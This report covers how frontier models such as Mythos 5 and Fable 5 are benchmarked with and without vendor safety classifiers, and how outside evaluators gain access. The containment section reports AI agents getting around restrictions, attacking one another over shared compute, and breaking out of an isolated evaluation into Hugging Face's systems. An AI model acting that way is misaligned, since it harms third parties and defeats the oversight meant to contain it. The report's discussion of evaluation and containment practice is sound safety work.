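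A benchmark's developers can instead let the vendor run the test. Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Mythos 5 using the harness supplied with the benchmark, and warned that its results might not be comparable with leaderboard entries from models tested as vendors deploy them. This gives readers a score for the unrestricted model, but they have to trust the vendor's account of the test. The vendor also sees the tasks, so this approach doesn't work for a benchmark that depends on secret questions.

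### Trusted-access programs

Vendors loosen the safeguards in a particular field for some customers through trusted-access programs, which first check who the customer is. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software. It also planned a program that other cybersecurity organizations could apply to, and one for a small number of life-science researchers.

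Each program lifts only some of the safeguards. The biology researchers were to get Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry classifiers removed and its cybersecurity classifiers still on. Glasswing members got a model with only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A tester running a broad index with both science questions and command-line tasks would therefore need two exemptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1, one of the September models, as having a different level of safeguards, designed to support security and life-science work. A trusted partner's score could therefore still reflect a few blocked requests.

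Anthropic's June announcement does not mention benchmark operators. A security firm that also publishes a benchmark might qualify for an exemption as a security firm, and a university lab might qualify for its biology research. A company that tests models on law, finance and office work fits neither description, but it needs an exemption less because that work seldom triggers the classifiers.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies security professionals and gives them models that are less likely to refuse or block their work. Like Anthropic's program, it is meant for people who defend computer systems, so a tester would have to qualify as one of them.

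Governments can also limit access. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US export controls of June 12 barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including users it had exempted from the classifiers. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, who did not necessarily receive them without classifiers.

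### What outside evaluators learned about Mythos 5

A few organizations test models before release for the vendor's risk assessment. Anthropic says it gives these evaluators versions with harmlessness training, "helpful-only" versions without it, or both.

Experts in the biology tests generally used the early helpful-only version. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found this version more capable overall than Mythos Preview, the previous model, and better at criticizing its own plans. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The panel's findings therefore apply to the released model only if that expectation is right.

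METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 through the API to help judge whether the model could automate AI research. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some on research and development, to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. If a model fails on such tasks, it probably can't manage harder projects. But Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, so the tasks did not provide an upper bound.

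METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread detailed instructions and, on a separate open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, and that its progress was roughly on trend. The judgment about progress was based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the company.

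Anthropic does not say which safeguards were active on the version METR tested. This matters especially for an upper bound on capability, because a task that a safeguard blocks looks like a task the model can't do, which makes the bound too low. One of Fable 5's classifiers covers frontier AI development, which is close to what METR was testing.

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Each range has a fixed goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment, and reaching it takes a chain of attacks on different machines.

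| Range | What it simulates | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network with weak security | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Similar |
| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defenses | Reached step 21 of 23 at best | Slightly more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Two of seven industrial milestones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

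The cyber classifiers were almost certainly off when the agent solved a whole range six times. They flagged nearly every ExploitBench run, and an agent blocked that often could hardly have solved the range so many times.

The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a foothold inside, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. If Mythos 5 also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, chance alone would produce a difference of three successes to none between equally able models about a fifth of the time.

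The ranges also had no active defenders, and nobody acted on the alarms the agent set off, so the results could overstate how well the model would do against a real company. The institute thinks the model would probably have done better with a larger token allowance, so the results could also understate what it can do in the simulation.

The institute also attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so it is one of the few outside organizations to have examined the model both with and without them. It described its findings on the safeguards as interim.

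### ARC Prize and the 30-day retention rule

A safeguard can also prevent a test. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. The rule also covered Mythos 5, so an exemption from the classifiers would not have avoided it. Buying access through another company's cloud would not have avoided it either. Anthropic said that zero data retention, under which a vendor doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses, was unavailable on every third-party platform that offered these models.

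ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. Its leaderboard uses unpublished puzzles that it has to send to the vendors' servers, and it calls the set "semi-private" because some may leak over time. If a puzzle leaked into training data, later models could score higher without being any better at unfamiliar problems. To limit this risk, ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

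Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize still declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Other evaluators held back their private prompts for the same reason.

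The classifiers were unlikely to fire on these puzzles, so Fable 5 would probably have scored about the same with them on as with them off, but for a time it had no verified score.

ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5 and now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated June 9, the model's launch date, but the leaderboard doesn't list the test date or the retention terms.

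The most likely explanation is a change in Anthropic's policy. On September 1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. On November 23, Bonifacic reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). ARC Prize has also listed both later Fable models, with a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3.

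### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules give some outside evaluators a stronger claim to access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

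The Act's obligations for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Signatories agree to evaluate systemic risks with state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match what realistic misusers could get out of the model. A vendor would find it hard to meet that standard using only scores from the model as served, with its safeguards on.

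They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. Exceptions apply if, for example, the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

After a model's release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

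This access is for studying systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and benchmark operators have no general right to it. Each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators. A group that runs an exploit-writing benchmark has a reasonable case for access, but one that tests legal drafting probably doesn't. Signatories also promise not to train on evaluators' prompts and outputs without permission. This would address part of ARC Prize's concern, though it doesn't require companies to delete the prompts.

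### Evaluators inside the companies

Before Mythos 5, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR unusually deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could use the companies' most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning during a one-month pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

In October, Anthropic made a longer-term arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine that information and publish their conclusions.

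Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its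 findings depended on them.

Redactions should be less of a problem for benchmark scores, because a pass rate with the classifiers off reveals far less about how a company builds its models than its research records do. Anthropic already publishes some of these scores. An evaluator with this access could supply the classifiers-off score missing from a paired comparison, if the company agreed to the test.

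In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements cover only a handful of organizations, so few others could repeat a test that relied on them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If an embedded evaluator published its scaffold, settings and task list, outsiders could at least repeat the half of the comparison that tests the model as served.

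### Containment for an unrestricted test

A tester who removes a product's approval prompts and sandbox has to replace them with other protection. This matters even more when the classifiers are off too, because nothing at the vendor's end will stop the agent from attacking a real system. The UK institute's results suggest that Mythos 5 could work its way through a small, poorly secured network from a single machine, and a tester's own office network might be one.

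The test machines therefore need to be separate from the tester's other systems. They should hold no real passwords and be able to connect only to the addresses the task requires. Somebody also has to watch the alarms and be able to stop the run.

Harmless tasks need containment too. Anthropic monitored its staff's early use of Mythos 5 and found that the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish its work. In one case, agents sharing computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another while trying to complete their assigned math problems. METR found in an August 2026 investigation that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated.

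If a task needs software from the internet, the tester can put a local copy inside the test network instead of opening a connection. The containment should be identical in the runs with and without the vendor's classifiers. If the tester locks down only the unrestricted run, the extra limits could cancel out some of the gain from removing the classifiers, making the safeguards' effect look smaller than it is.

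Testers also need to protect the account. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A key to a model without classifiers would be a more valuable target, so testers should keep it outside the container and route the agent's requests through a separate program that adds the key.
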